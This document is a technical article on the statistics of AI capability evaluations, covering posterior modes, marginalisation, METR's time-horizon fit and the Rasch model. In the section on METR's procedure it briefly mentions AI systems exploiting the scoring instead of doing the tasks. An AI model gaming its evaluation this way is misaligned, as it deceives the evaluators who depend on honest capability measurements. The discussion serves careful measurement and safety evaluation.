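# Reporting uncertainty in AI capability estimates: joint modes, marginal modes and what to publish

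## Capability evaluations as statistical estimates

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, record which ones it completes, and use the results to estimate something more general, such as the share of similar tasks it would complete. The estimate is always uncertain, because the tasks are only a sample of the work that matters and the same system may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bayesian statistics expresses this uncertainty as a probability distribution over all the unknown quantities. A headline has room for only a few figures summarizing that distribution, and different reasonable choices of figures can imply different capabilities.

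The choice matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers run many of these evaluations before release, and the results influence whether they release a system and with what safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to systems they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the systems could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A system that solves few test tasks may be weak, or there may have been too few tasks to reveal its ability.

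AI researchers call a system such as ChatGPT a "model", while statisticians use the word for a set of assumptions about how data arise. Below, "model" has only the statistical sense, and "AI system" refers to what is being tested.

### Why the task sets are small

Popular benchmarks can have thousands of items, but tests of advanced or specialised abilities typically have tens to hundreds (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Position*), mainly because they are expensive to make. CUAD, a test of contract reading, has 510 documents. Law students labelled them and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. More than 60 mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, which has around 300 problems in 23 categories. Some categories have fewer than three problems, too few to estimate ability in that branch of mathematics reliably.

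Benchmarks cost more as AI systems improve, because evaluators need harder tasks to tell strong systems apart. GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, later benchmarks cost ever more, partly because evaluators must also pay skilled people to attempt the tasks for comparison.

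Running the tests takes time too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, describes one evaluation step by step. METR runs the AI system six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but in practice it takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and human reviewers have to check for runs in which the system exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

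The evidence is weakest for long tasks, where the limits of the strongest new systems probably lie. Such tasks are the scarcest, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human completion times of long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

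### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In the simplest case, the only unknown is an AI system's success rate θ, the probability that it solves a new task of a given kind. Suppose the system attempts 12 independent tasks of that kind and solves 3.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes θ before the data arrive. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The analysis then uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results at each possible value of θ. Each success contributes a factor θ and each failure a factor 1 − θ, so the likelihood here is θ³(1 − θ)⁹. The observed results are about 4.8 times as probable at a success rate of 25% as at 50%.

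Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior. This is the distribution over θ after the data are in:

$$p(\theta \mid y) = 2860\,\theta^{3}(1-\theta)^{9}$$

Here y stands for the data. This curve is a Beta(4, 10) distribution. In general, a uniform prior gives a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) posterior.

With so few tasks, the curve is broad. Its central 95% runs from about 9% to 54%, so the system might rarely succeed or might succeed more than half the time. If the system had solved 30 of 120 tasks, the same share, the range would narrow to roughly 18% to 33%.

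### Several unknowns at once

Real analyses usually have more than one unknown. Tasks differ in difficulty and graders differ in strictness, and a statistical model that accounts for these differences needs extra parameters. The quantity of interest is the unknown the evaluation is meant to estimate. A nuisance parameter is an unknown that the model needs but that readers of the result are not interested in. Estimating all the unknowns together from the data gives a joint posterior, which is a distribution over every combination of their values.

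A small invented example shows how to get from there to the quantity of interest. Suppose an AI system has either low or high ability, the grader was either lenient or strict, and the analysis has produced these four probabilities:

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| High ability | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

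The evaluators want to know about ability. High ability can occur with either kind of grader, so its probability is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. Adding across a row in this way is marginalisation, and the right-hand column is the marginal posterior of ability. (The largest single cell nevertheless belongs to low ability, so the most probable combination and the most probable ability disagree.)

When the unknowns vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Write ψ for the quantity of interest and λ for the nuisance parameters. Then

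$$p(\psi \mid y) = \int p(\psi, \lambda \mid y)\, d\lambda$$

For each value of ψ, the integral adds up the joint posterior over every value of λ, rather than using only the best λ or a convenient guess. The result for ψ therefore reflects uncertainty about the grader and anything else in λ.

Few realistic models allow this integral to be done by hand, so software produces posterior draws instead. Each draw is a row with one simulated value for every unknown, and combinations of values appear in proportion to their posterior probability. Marginalising then only requires reading the column for the quantity of interest and ignoring the others. In 1,000 draws from the table above, about 550 rows would show high ability, some with a lenient grader and some with a strict one. The rows should stay intact, because shuffling the columns separately would preserve each marginal posterior but destroy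 the correlations between values.

Bowyer and colleagues apply the method to tests whose questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. Their model has an overall success rate θ, a separate success rate for each cluster, and a parameter d that controls how much the cluster rates vary around θ. They integrate out the cluster rates analytically, then simulate thousands of pairs of θ and d from the prior. They weight each pair by the likelihood of the data under that pair, resample the pairs by weight, and compute the interval from the resampled θ values alone.

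In their simulations, this was the only method tested whose intervals contained the true θ at the stated rate for every sample size. The comparison favors the method somewhat, since the simulated data came from the model it assumed. It still shows what goes wrong in small samples when an analysis ignores the clusters.

### METR's time-horizon fit

The best-known capability estimate with more than one unknown is METR's time horizon, which measures an AI system's ability by how long tasks take people. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system would probably solve about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, so the two hours are not the time the system spends working.

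The estimate is based on a fixed set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version in use from January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 AI systems with this version, and most of the new estimates fell inside the earlier intervals.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assigns each task a human time. Several software engineers, typically about four, attempt the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average suited to quantities that vary by multiples). For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

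The AI system then attempts every task several times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. In a 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives eight runs per task as typical, slightly more than the six on its web page. The fit assumes that the probability of success falls smoothly as the human time t rises:

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

This is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, with two unknowns for each AI system. The horizon h is the task length at which the success probability is one half. The slope b determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 2 to the power −b, so a large b means a sharp boundary between tasks the system can do and tasks it cannot.

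The same curve yields a horizon for any other level of reliability. For 80%, set the success probability to 0.8. The term (t/h)ᵇ must then equal 1/4, and solving for t gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/b}$$

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* tabulates METR's data file as of October 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, which Anthropic released in February 2026, it lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The 80% horizon is roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

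METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 near-identical tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate uncertainty, it uses a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. METR draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within the families, then attempts within the tasks, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the refitted horizons gives the published 95% interval.

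METR's method is not Bayesian, and METR lists a fully Bayesian version among the changes it has not yet made. However, its best-fitting pair (h, b) is the highest point of the joint posterior if the prior is flat over b and the logarithm of h and the weighted likelihood is treated as an ordinary one. The bootstrap also produces a list of (h, b) pairs that resembles a list of posterior draws, but it measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, not how probable each value is.

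METR has since moved on from this task set and published new measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to a summary of *MIT Technology Review* coverage in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The older fit is still the better teaching example because its formula is simple and other researchers have reanalysed its data in detail.

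### One number and one interval

Most readers see a single figure with a range. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra quotes a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She does not take the 12 hours literally, and attributes the wide interval to the system having completed nearly all the tasks in the set. The longest task would take a person no more than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is more than twice as long as any task METR had tested.

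A wide interval is at least candid about h. It carries no information about b, and two systems can differ a great deal there. In Metavert's table GPT-5.2, an OpenAI system, has a 50% horizon of about 5.9 hours, half that of Claude Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon is about 66 minutes, almost the same. Somebody worried about occasional success at long tasks would rank the two systems far apart, while somebody who needed dependable work would hardly distinguish them. (METR corrected an error in its handling of the slope in March 2026.)

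The fit leaves out other unknowns entirely. METR treats each human time as exact, although its own analysis found that one expert estimate in five misses the true length by more than a factor of about four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizon intervals widened by 14%. Nguyen and Fithian go further and give each of the 228 tasks its own unknown difficulty, which human time predicts only imperfectly. Their analysis covers 26 AI systems, so each published horizon depends on a model with hundreds of unknowns.

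Publishing a second interval, for the 80% horizon, is not enough to work out the uncertainty in a predicted success rate. Suppose a safety team wants to know how likely Claude Opus 4.6 is to complete a harmful task that would take a person four hours. If such tasks resemble METR's, a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 give about 66%. The uncertainty in that figure depends on which slopes go with which horizons, which two separate intervals do not show.

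## Why the joint mode and the marginal mode differ

In the invented grader example, the most probable combination does not include the most probable ability, because the probability of high ability is split between two sizeable cells. The joint and marginal modes can differ in the same way for continuous unknowns such as success rates and time horizons, where a short formula approximates the gap.

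### The two modes

As before, ψ is the quantity of interest, λ stands for the nuisance parameters and y for the data. The joint mode is the pair of values at which the joint posterior density is highest:

$$(\hat\psi, \hat\lambda) = \arg\max_{\psi,\,\lambda}\; p(\psi, \lambda \mid y)$$

The marginal mode is the value of ψ at which the marginal posterior density is highest, after integration over λ:

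$$\tilde\psi = \arg\max_{\psi} \int p(\psi, \lambda \mid y)\, d\lambda$$

An analyst who reports a capability from the joint mode takes the pair of values where the joint density is highest and reports only the first. If the quantity of interest is a function of the model's unknowns, such as the product of two success rates, the analyst evaluates that function at the joint mode.

Joint modes are popular because they take little computation to find. An optimiser can find the highest point of a density without computing any integrals, and most fitting software returns that point as the "maximum a posteriori" (MAP) estimate. METR's best-fitting pair of horizon and slope is a joint mode under the flat priors described earlier.

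A density is probability per unit of the unknowns, so a very high density over a tiny region can hold less probability than a moderate density over a large one. The textbook chapter *Maximum Likelihood and Clustering* gives an extreme example of this when fitting several bell curves to data points. If one curve is centred exactly on a data point and its variance shrinks toward zero, the density grows without limit. An optimiser that gets close to this solution will never leave it, although the region around it usually holds very little probability.

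### The profile and the width

To see how the two modes are related, hold ψ at some value and look at how the joint density varies with λ. This slice has a highest point, at a value of λ that generally depends on ψ. Call the height there r(ψ). As ψ varies, these heights trace out the profile:

$$r(\psi) = \max_{\lambda}\; p(\psi, \lambda \mid y)$$

The profile peaks at the joint mode's value of ψ because maximising over λ and then over ψ gives the same maximum as maximising over both together.

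The marginal density at ψ is the area under the slice, not its height. If the slice has a single smooth peak, a Gaussian curve matches it well near the top:

$$p(\psi, \lambda \mid y) \approx r(\psi)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\lambda - \hat\lambda(\psi))^2}{2\,w(\psi)^2}\right)$$

Here w(ψ) is the standard deviation of the matching Gaussian. It measures how uncertain the nuisance parameter λ remains once ψ is fixed. w² is minus one divided by the second derivative of the log density with respect to λ at the peak, so w is smaller when the log density curves more sharply there.

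The area under a Gaussian curve is its height times its standard deviation times √(2π). Therefore

$$p(\psi \mid y) \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\; r(\psi)\, w(\psi)$$

Suppose the slice at one value of ψ has height 1.0 and width 0.1, and the slice at another has height 0.8 and width 0.2. The first slice is taller, so the profile is higher at the first value. But the second slice has a larger area, about 0.40 compared with about 0.25, so the marginal posterior is higher at the second value.

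Replacing an integral with the area under a matching Gaussian is called Laplace's method. Tierney and Kadane (1986), in *Accurate Approximations for Posterior Moments and Marginal Densities*, worked out how accurate it is for marginal posteriors and credited the idea to a 1982 comment by Leonard. With several nuisance parameters, the formula stays the same except that the width becomes the square root of the determinant of their covariance matrix at fixed ψ, which measures the volume they can plausibly occupy.

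Tierney and Kadane tried the approximation on survival times of 82 patients in Stanford's heart-transplant program, using a model with three unknowns. The area under the approximate densities was about 1.2 instead of 1, but this does not affect the mode, because multiplying a curve by a constant does not move its peak. After rescaling, the plotted densities were indistinguishable from those computed by a much slower numerical integration. A plain Gaussian approximation to the marginal posterior of one of the unknowns was visibly different.

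They also showed that this pattern is general. The relative error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, but most of that error is a constant factor across the curve. The remaining error, in the curve's shape near its peak, shrinks in proportion to n to the power −3/2. Quadrupling the data cuts this remaining error by a factor of about eight but only halves the error of the plain Gaussian approximation.

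The approximation needs a single peak in each slice. *On marginals and profiled posteriors for cosmological parameter estimation* (Kerscher and Weller, 2024) shows it failing on a banana-shaped posterior, where some slices cut through both arms. In those slices, the profile follows only the higher arm and Laplace's method measures only that arm's width, so the resulting curve is too narrow and peaks in the wrong place.

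### How far the mode moves

Taking logarithms turns the product of profile and width into a sum:

$$\log p(\psi \mid y) \approx \log r(\psi) + \log w(\psi) + \text{constant}$$

Near its peak, the log profile is roughly a downward parabola, −(ψ − ψ̂)²/(2s²), where s is the spread of the profile. Over the same short range the log width is roughly a straight line. The sum peaks where the downward slope of the parabola cancels the slope of the line, that is, where (ψ − ψ̂)/s² equals the derivative of log w. This gives the first-order shift:

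$$\tilde\psi - \hat\psi \;\approx\; s^2 \,\frac{d \log w}{d\psi}\bigg|_{\psi = \hat\psi}$$

The marginal mode therefore lies on the side of the joint mode where the nuisance parameters have a wider plausible range. Only relative changes in the width w matter, because doubling w everywhere adds a constant to log w and leaves its slope unchanged. The shift grows with the square of the profile's spread, so the same slope moves the mode much further when the profile is broad than when it is narrow.

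### Correlation is not the cause

It is tempting to blame correlation between the quantity of interest and the nuisance parameters. A joint Gaussian posterior shows that this is mistaken. Let ψ and λ have standard deviations σ_ψ and σ_λ and correlation ρ. For a fixed ψ, the distribution of λ is Gaussian with standard deviation

$$w = \sigma_\lambda \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The formula does not contain ψ, so the slices all have the same width, the derivative of log w is zero, and the modes coincide. A strong correlation makes every slice narrow (at ρ = 0.99 each has only 14% of the full standard deviation), and the centre of the slice moves steadily as ψ changes, but neither effect separates the modes. Kerscher and Weller computed both curves for a Gaussian with a correlation of −0.5, and the profile, rescaled to unit area, exactly matched the marginal posterior.

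A large shift can also occur without any correlation. In another of their examples, the parameter of interest has a marginal posterior centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at zero. The nuisance parameter is centred at zero for every value of the parameter of interest, so the correlation is zero, but the nuisance parameter's spread falls as the parameter of interest rises. The marginal mode is 1, while the profile peaks above 1.5.

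Cosmologists call this a volume effect, and it arises when a theory adds a new ingredient with properties of its own. If the amount of the ingredient is close to zero, its other properties hardly affect what astronomers observe, so the data cannot constrain them and the plausible region widens. An AI evaluation could have the same structure. If a system almost never gets past the first stage of a task, its attempts reveal little about how it would do at the second.

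Kerscher and Weller then varied how strongly the width depended on the parameter of interest. The profile moved but the marginal posterior did not, which they count in favor of reporting the marginal. However, the marginal was fixed by construction, because they chose it first and then attached a nuisance parameter to it, so its stability is weaker evidence than it looks. The example does show that a change in width is enough to make the modes differ.

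### A normal sample

The best-known instance of the shift is a formula that many people learn without an explanation. Suppose an AI system's score on some task varies from run to run according to a normal distribution, and evaluators want to know how variable it is. They have n scores. The standard deviation σ is the quantity of interest and the mean μ is a nuisance parameter. Let x̄ be the average score and S the sum of squared deviations from it. With a prior that is flat in μ and in log σ, the joint posterior density in those two coordinates is

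$$p(\mu, \log\sigma \mid y) \propto \sigma^{-n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{S + n(\mu - \bar x)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For any σ, the density is highest at μ = x̄. Substituting that value gives the profile σ⁻ⁿ exp(−S/2σ²), which peaks at σ² = S/n, so this is the variance at the joint mode.

To find the marginal posterior, integrate over μ. The part that depends on μ is a Gaussian curve with standard deviation σ/√n, and its area is proportional to σ. The integral therefore multiplies the profile by σ, and the exponent changes from −n to −(n − 1):

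$$p(\log\sigma \mid y) \propto \sigma^{-(n-1)} \exp\!\left(-\frac{S}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The marginal density of σ² peaks at S/(n − 1). With five scores and S = 20, the joint mode gives a variance of 4 and the marginal mode gives 5.

We can check the shift formula against the exact answer. The width w is σ/√n, so the slope of log w against log σ is 1. The second derivative of the log profile at its peak is −2n, so s² is 1/(2n). The predicted shift in log σ is therefore 1/(2n), while the exact shift is ½ log(n/(n − 1)). For n = 5, these are 0.100 and 0.112. The predicted variance is then 4.89, and the exact variance is 5.

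The squared deviations of the scores have their smallest sum when measured from the scores' own average. The true mean is almost certainly some other value, so the sum of squared deviations from it is larger. The joint mode underestimates the variability because it treats the average as the true mean. The marginal posterior for σ accounts for all possible values of the mean, and the range of plausible values widens as σ increases, so its mode is at a larger σ. Pocket calculators offer both estimators, on keys usually labelled with n and n − 1. MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, uses these keys to explain a similar gap between estimates in much larger models.

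The divisor n − 1 comes partly from the choice of prior and scale. *Inferring a Gaussian distribution* (Minka, 1998) uses a different prior and takes the modes on the scale of the variance itself, which gives a joint mode of S/(n + 3) and a marginal mode of S/(n + 2). Integrating out the mean again lowers the divisor by one, but both estimates are smaller than before.

### A two-stage task

Capability evaluations often concern success rates, for which the shift can go the other way. Suppose a dangerous task has two stages, such as finding a flaw in a computer network and then using it to take control. The evaluators test the stages separately, starting each second-stage attempt from a completed first stage. The AI system succeeds in 3 of 5 attempts at stage one and 1 of 5 at stage two. Let a and b be the success rates at stages one and two. If success at stage two does not depend on how the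 system got through stage one, the overall success rate is θ = ab.

With uniform priors on a and b, the joint posterior is

$$p(a, b \mid y) \propto a^3(1-a)^2 \; b\,(1-b)^4$$

It peaks at a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the observed shares, so the joint mode implies an overall success rate of 0.12.

To get the marginal posterior of θ, add up the density over every pair (a, b) whose product is θ. For a given a, the second rate must be θ/a, and a must be at least θ because b cannot exceed 1. The result is

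$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto \theta \int_{\theta}^{1} a\,(1-a)^2 \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{a}\right)^{4} da$$

This curve peaks at about 0.086, which is a success rate of about one in twelve. The other summary of the evaluation gives a rate of about one in eight, based on the same ten attempts and the same priors.

Changing width explains the gap here too. The calculation is simplest with θ and log a as coordinates. Replacing b by θ stretches lengths by a factor of a, and replacing a by log a shrinks them by the same factor, so areas and densities are unchanged and the joint mode still gives 0.12. The width is the standard deviation of log a at a fixed overall success rate. This width is about 0.40 at θ = 0.06, 0.34 at θ = 0.12 and 0.25 at θ = 0.24.

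Many combinations of stage rates can produce a low overall rate. The system might be good at stage one and poor at stage two, or middling at one and somewhat better at the other than the results suggest. A high overall rate requires both stage rates to be fairly high, so fewer combinations produce one.

At the joint mode, log w falls by about 2.8 per unit of θ, and the profile has a spread of 0.116. The predicted shift is 0.116² × (−2.8), or about −0.038. The predicted marginal mode is therefore 0.082, close to the exact value of 0.086. With only five attempts per stage, a first-order formula could easily have been less accurate.

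### Modes depend on the scale

Another weakness of the joint mode of 0.12 is that it depends on the analyst's choice of coordinates. Suppose a colleague describes the same posterior by overall success θ and stage-one success a, which seems the natural choice for someone who cares about θ. The data and priors are unchanged, and every event has the same probability as before.

The density does change. For a fixed a, a small step in b produces a step in θ that is a times as long. The same probability is now spread over a different length, so the density per unit of θ is the density per unit of b divided by a:

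$$p(\theta, a \mid y) \propto a^2(1-a)^2\; b\,(1-b)^4, \qquad b = \theta/a$$

The power of a has dropped from three to two, and the peak has moved to a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. The colleague's joint mode implies an overall success rate of 0.10.

The marginal mode does not depend on how the nuisance parameter is expressed, since integration removes that parameter in any case. It does depend on the scale of the quantity of interest. The density per unit of log θ is θ times the density per unit of θ, which gives larger values more weight. On the log scale the marginal mode is about 0.175, twice the earlier figure. Putting both coordinates on log scales moves the joint mode as well:

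| Coordinates | Overall success at the joint mode | Marginal mode of overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one, stage two | 0.12 | 0.086 |
| Overall success, stage one | 0.10 | 0.086 |
| Log overall success, log stage one | 0.22 | 0.175 |

All of these figures describe a single posterior, and the largest is more than two and a half times the smallest. *Maximum Likelihood and Clustering* lists this "basis-dependent" behavior among the reasons for disliking posterior modes. In general, if u is a smooth one-to-one function of θ, then

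$$p(u \mid y) = p(\theta \mid y)\left|\frac{d\theta}{du}\right|$$

The extra factor varies with θ unless the change of scale is linear, and so it usually moves the peak.

Time horizons are especially prone to this problem because analysts switch freely between hours and the logarithm of hours. Suppose the posterior for a horizon is normal on the log scale, centred at 10 hours with a standard deviation of 0.6 in natural logarithms. The mode is 10 hours on the log scale but about 7 hours on the ordinary scale. A report of "the most probable horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale.

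Maximum likelihood estimates do not have this problem. A likelihood is the probability of the data at given parameter values, so relabelling the parameters requires no correction factor. In the two-stage task, the maximum likelihood estimate of overall success is 0.12 in every set of coordinates. It coincides with the first joint mode because the priors were uniform on the scales the first analyst used. However, the maximum likelihood estimate still uses only the height of each slice and ignores its width.

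### Which mode is closer to the posterior mean

Joint and marginal modes can both be used to approximate the posterior mean, which statisticians often want because it minimises the expected squared error. In the 1970s, computing the mean for a realistic model could require laborious numerical integration. O'Hagan (1976), in *Posterior Joint and Marginal Modes*, observed that people often used joint modes to avoid this work. He presented straightforward ways to compute marginal modes in a wide variety of models, and discussed whether they approximate posterior means better than joint modes do.

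Tempelman and Gianola later cited him, in *Marginal maximum likelihood estimation of variance components in Poisson mixed models*, for the claim that marginal modes are the better estimators. Their own example supports it. They simulated embryo counts from cows with a genetic variance of 0.05. The marginal mode of that variance was 0.035, but the joint mode was useless because the joint density rose to infinity as the variance approached zero.

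A good general argument also favors summarizing the marginal posterior. The posterior mean of ψ depends only on the marginal posterior, so a summary of the marginal posterior at least describes the right distribution. Wang, Rutledge and Gianola use this reasoning in *Marginal inferences about variance components in a mixed linear model* to recommend the mode of each variance's marginal posterior over one component of a joint mode.

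The marginal mode is not always closer to the posterior mean than the joint mode is. The joint mode differs from the mean by two shifts, one from the changing width of the joint posterior and one from the skewness of the marginal posterior. The marginal mode accounts for only the first. It is therefore closer to the mean when both shifts go in the same direction, but can be farther away when they go in opposite directions.

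In the normal sample with five scores and S = 20, the variance estimate rises from 4 at the joint mode to 5 at the marginal mode, then to about 6.6 at the value corresponding to the posterior mean of log σ. O'Hagan's preference is correct in this case.

The marginal mode does worse on the two-stage task. Accounting for the changing width moves the estimate down from the joint mode of 0.12 to the marginal mode of 0.086, but the long upper tail puts the posterior mean at about 0.163. The joint mode is closer to the mean, though only because it leaves out two corrections that partly cancel. On log scales, the joint mode is 0.22, the marginal mode is 0.175, and the mean of log θ corresponds to about 0.127, so the marginal mode is closer. Which mode better approximates the mean can therefore depend on the scale, even for one posterior.

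The estimates also depend on how much the analyst integrates out. MacKay considers objects whose true values come from the same normal distribution, whose spread is unknown. Four of them give measurements of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, each with a measurement error of about 1. If the analyst integrates out the unknown spread and then finds the joint mode of the four true values, the estimates are a sensible 2.8, −2.8, 2.4 and −2.4.

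Adding four more objects that nobody has measured provides no information, yet the same procedure then puts the first four values at about 0.04 and −0.04, with an error bar of only 0.11. Integrating out the spread does not prevent this, because the analyst still maximises over eight other unknowns. The marginal mode as defined above avoids the problem because it integrates out everything except the quantity of interest.

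### What happens as the data grow

Suppose the evaluators collect more data while the number of nuisance parameters stays the same. The log posterior then grows roughly in proportion to n, and every peak becomes sharper. The spread of the profile shrinks like 1/√n, and so does the width of each slice:

$$s \approx \frac{s_1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad w(\psi) \approx \frac{c(\psi)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here s₁ is a constant and c(ψ) describes how the width varies with ψ. The factor 1/√n scales all the slices equally, so it disappears from the derivative of log w. The shift becomes

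$$\tilde\psi - \hat\psi \approx \frac{s_1^2}{n}\,\frac{d\log c}{d\psi}$$

The gap between the joint mode and the marginal mode shrinks like 1/n as the sample size n grows, while the posterior's width shrinks like 1/√n. The ratio of the gap to the posterior's width therefore shrinks like 1/√n.

In the normal sample, the first-order formula gives a shift of 1/√(2n) times the spread, which is about 32% of the spread with 5 scores, 10% with 50 and 3% with 500. In the two-stage task, the shift also shrinks relative to the spread as the number of attempts grows. If the system had succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts at stage one and 10 of 50 at stage two, the joint mode would still imply 0.12. The marginal mode would be about 0.116 and the spread about 0.037, so the difference would affect hardly any decision.

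The effects of skewness and scale also fade as the data become more informative. Wang and colleagues simulated breeding records of various sizes and compared the mean, median and mode of each marginal posterior. The three summaries differed with 10 families of 5 animals, but were nearly equal with 50 to 1,000 families if the family differences were large enough to detect. When those differences were very small compared with the noise, the posteriors became nearly symmetric only with 10,000 families. The number of records is therefore an imperfect guide to how closely the summaries will agree, which depends on how informative the records are about the quantity of interest.

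For the small task sets common in capability evaluations, the joint and marginal modes can realistically differ by a third of the posterior's spread. Adding tasks closes this gap, as long as it doesn't also add unknowns. A model that gives every task its own difficulty doesn't meet this condition, because the number of nuisance parameters grows as fast as the data.

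## When every task adds an unknown difficulty

In the normal sample, the joint mode understated the variance because it treated the scores' own average as the true mean. With only one mean to estimate, more data cure the problem. In 1948 Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott gave an example in which more data do not help. Suppose evaluators score an AI system J times on each of N tasks. Each task has its own unknown mean score, and the run-to-run variance σ² is the same for all of them. Maximum likelihood then estimates σ² by the average squared deviation of the scores from their own task's average. *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott* (2016) gives the correction, which is to multiply by J/(J − 1). With two scores per task, the uncorrected estimate settles at half the true variance, however many tasks the evaluators add. (MML is minimum message length, a rival method of estimation that the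 paper finds no better on this problem.)

The shift formula explains why. Each task's unknown mean contributes a factor proportional to σ to the width w, so with N tasks the slope of log w against log σ is N. With two scores per task, the squared spread of the profile is 1/(4N). The predicted shift in log σ is the product of the two, which is 0.25 for any N (the exact figure is 0.35). The spread shrinks as N grows, so with 100 tasks the joint mode is about seven spreads away from the marginal mode.

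*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) argues that when maximum likelihood goes wrong in this way, the model is probably ill-defined and the analyst should recast it first. That is easy here because the difference between a task's two scores does not depend on the task's mean, so an analyst who keeps only the differences has one unknown left. *A maximum likelihood method for the incidental parameter problem* (2009) looks for such transformations in general. In one of its simulations, with 100 units, two observations per unit and a true coefficient of −0.50, its estimator averaged −0.505 and a competing estimator averaged −0.548.

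### Item response theory and the Rasch model

Most evaluations record passes and failures, which are usually analyzed with item response theory. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. Every test-taker has an ability and every item has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on both. In an AI evaluation, the test-takers are AI systems and the items are tasks.

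The simplest version is the Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. For a system of ability c and a task of difficulty d,

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c-d)}}$$

The odds that a system succeeds at a task are e raised to the power c − d, where c is the system's ability and d is the task's difficulty. Both are measured in logits, and one extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A system has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. More complex versions of the model also give each task a slope, which determines how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones.

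METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of human completion time in place of difficulty. METR gets that time separately from the fit, so adding a task adds no unknown. This assumes that human time measures difficulty accurately. An evaluator who doesn't want to assume this has to estimate the difficulties.

Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine the overall level, but this is easy to fix. *Problematic Posteriors*, part of the manual for the Bayesian sampling program Stan, shows the effect in a simpler model where only the sum of two unknowns matters. Without priors, the central 90% of draws for one of them ran from about −2,300 to 6,000. Weak priors cut the range to about −12 to 12. Fixing one ability at zero also works for the Rasch model, and the gap between two abilities is unaffected either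 way.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI evaluation, attributes the Rasch model's special status partly to the sufficiency of sum scores. If every system attempts the same tasks, the number of tasks a system solves contains everything the data reveal about its ability. Likewise, the number of successes on a task contains everything the data reveal about its difficulty, so an analyst can eliminate the difficulty by holding that number fixed.

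### How the joint mode doubles a gap

Suppose systems A and B each attempt every task in a set once. We want to estimate the gap in their abilities, Δ = c_A − c_B. Each task's difficulty is unknown and has a flat prior.

Take a single task that exactly one system solves. The odds of success are e^(c_A − d) for A and e^(c_B − d) for B. The ratio of the two ways to disagree is the ratio of these odds, and d cancels:

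$$\frac{p(\text{only A solves})}{p(\text{only B solves})} = e^{\,c_A - c_B} = e^{\Delta}$$

Among tasks that exactly one system solves, the probability that A is the solver does not depend on the task's difficulty. If A alone solves 73 tasks and B alone solves 27, the conditional maximum likelihood estimate of Δ is log(73/27), or 0.99 logits, with a standard error of about 0.23. Tasks that both systems solve, or that neither solves, do not affect this estimate.

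The joint mode treats the same data differently. For any proposed gap, it gives each task whichever difficulty makes that task's result most probable. Write s for the Rasch probability of success when ability exceeds difficulty by half the gap:

| Result on a task | Most favourable difficulty | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve it | Infinitely easy | 1 |
| Neither solves it | Infinitely hard | 1 |
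| Only A solves it | Midway between A and B | s² |
| Only B solves it | Midway between A and B | (1 − s)² |

The first two rows do not involve Δ, so those tasks are uninformative here too. The other 100 tasks give a profile of

$$r(\Delta) = s^{146}(1-s)^{54}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/2}}$$

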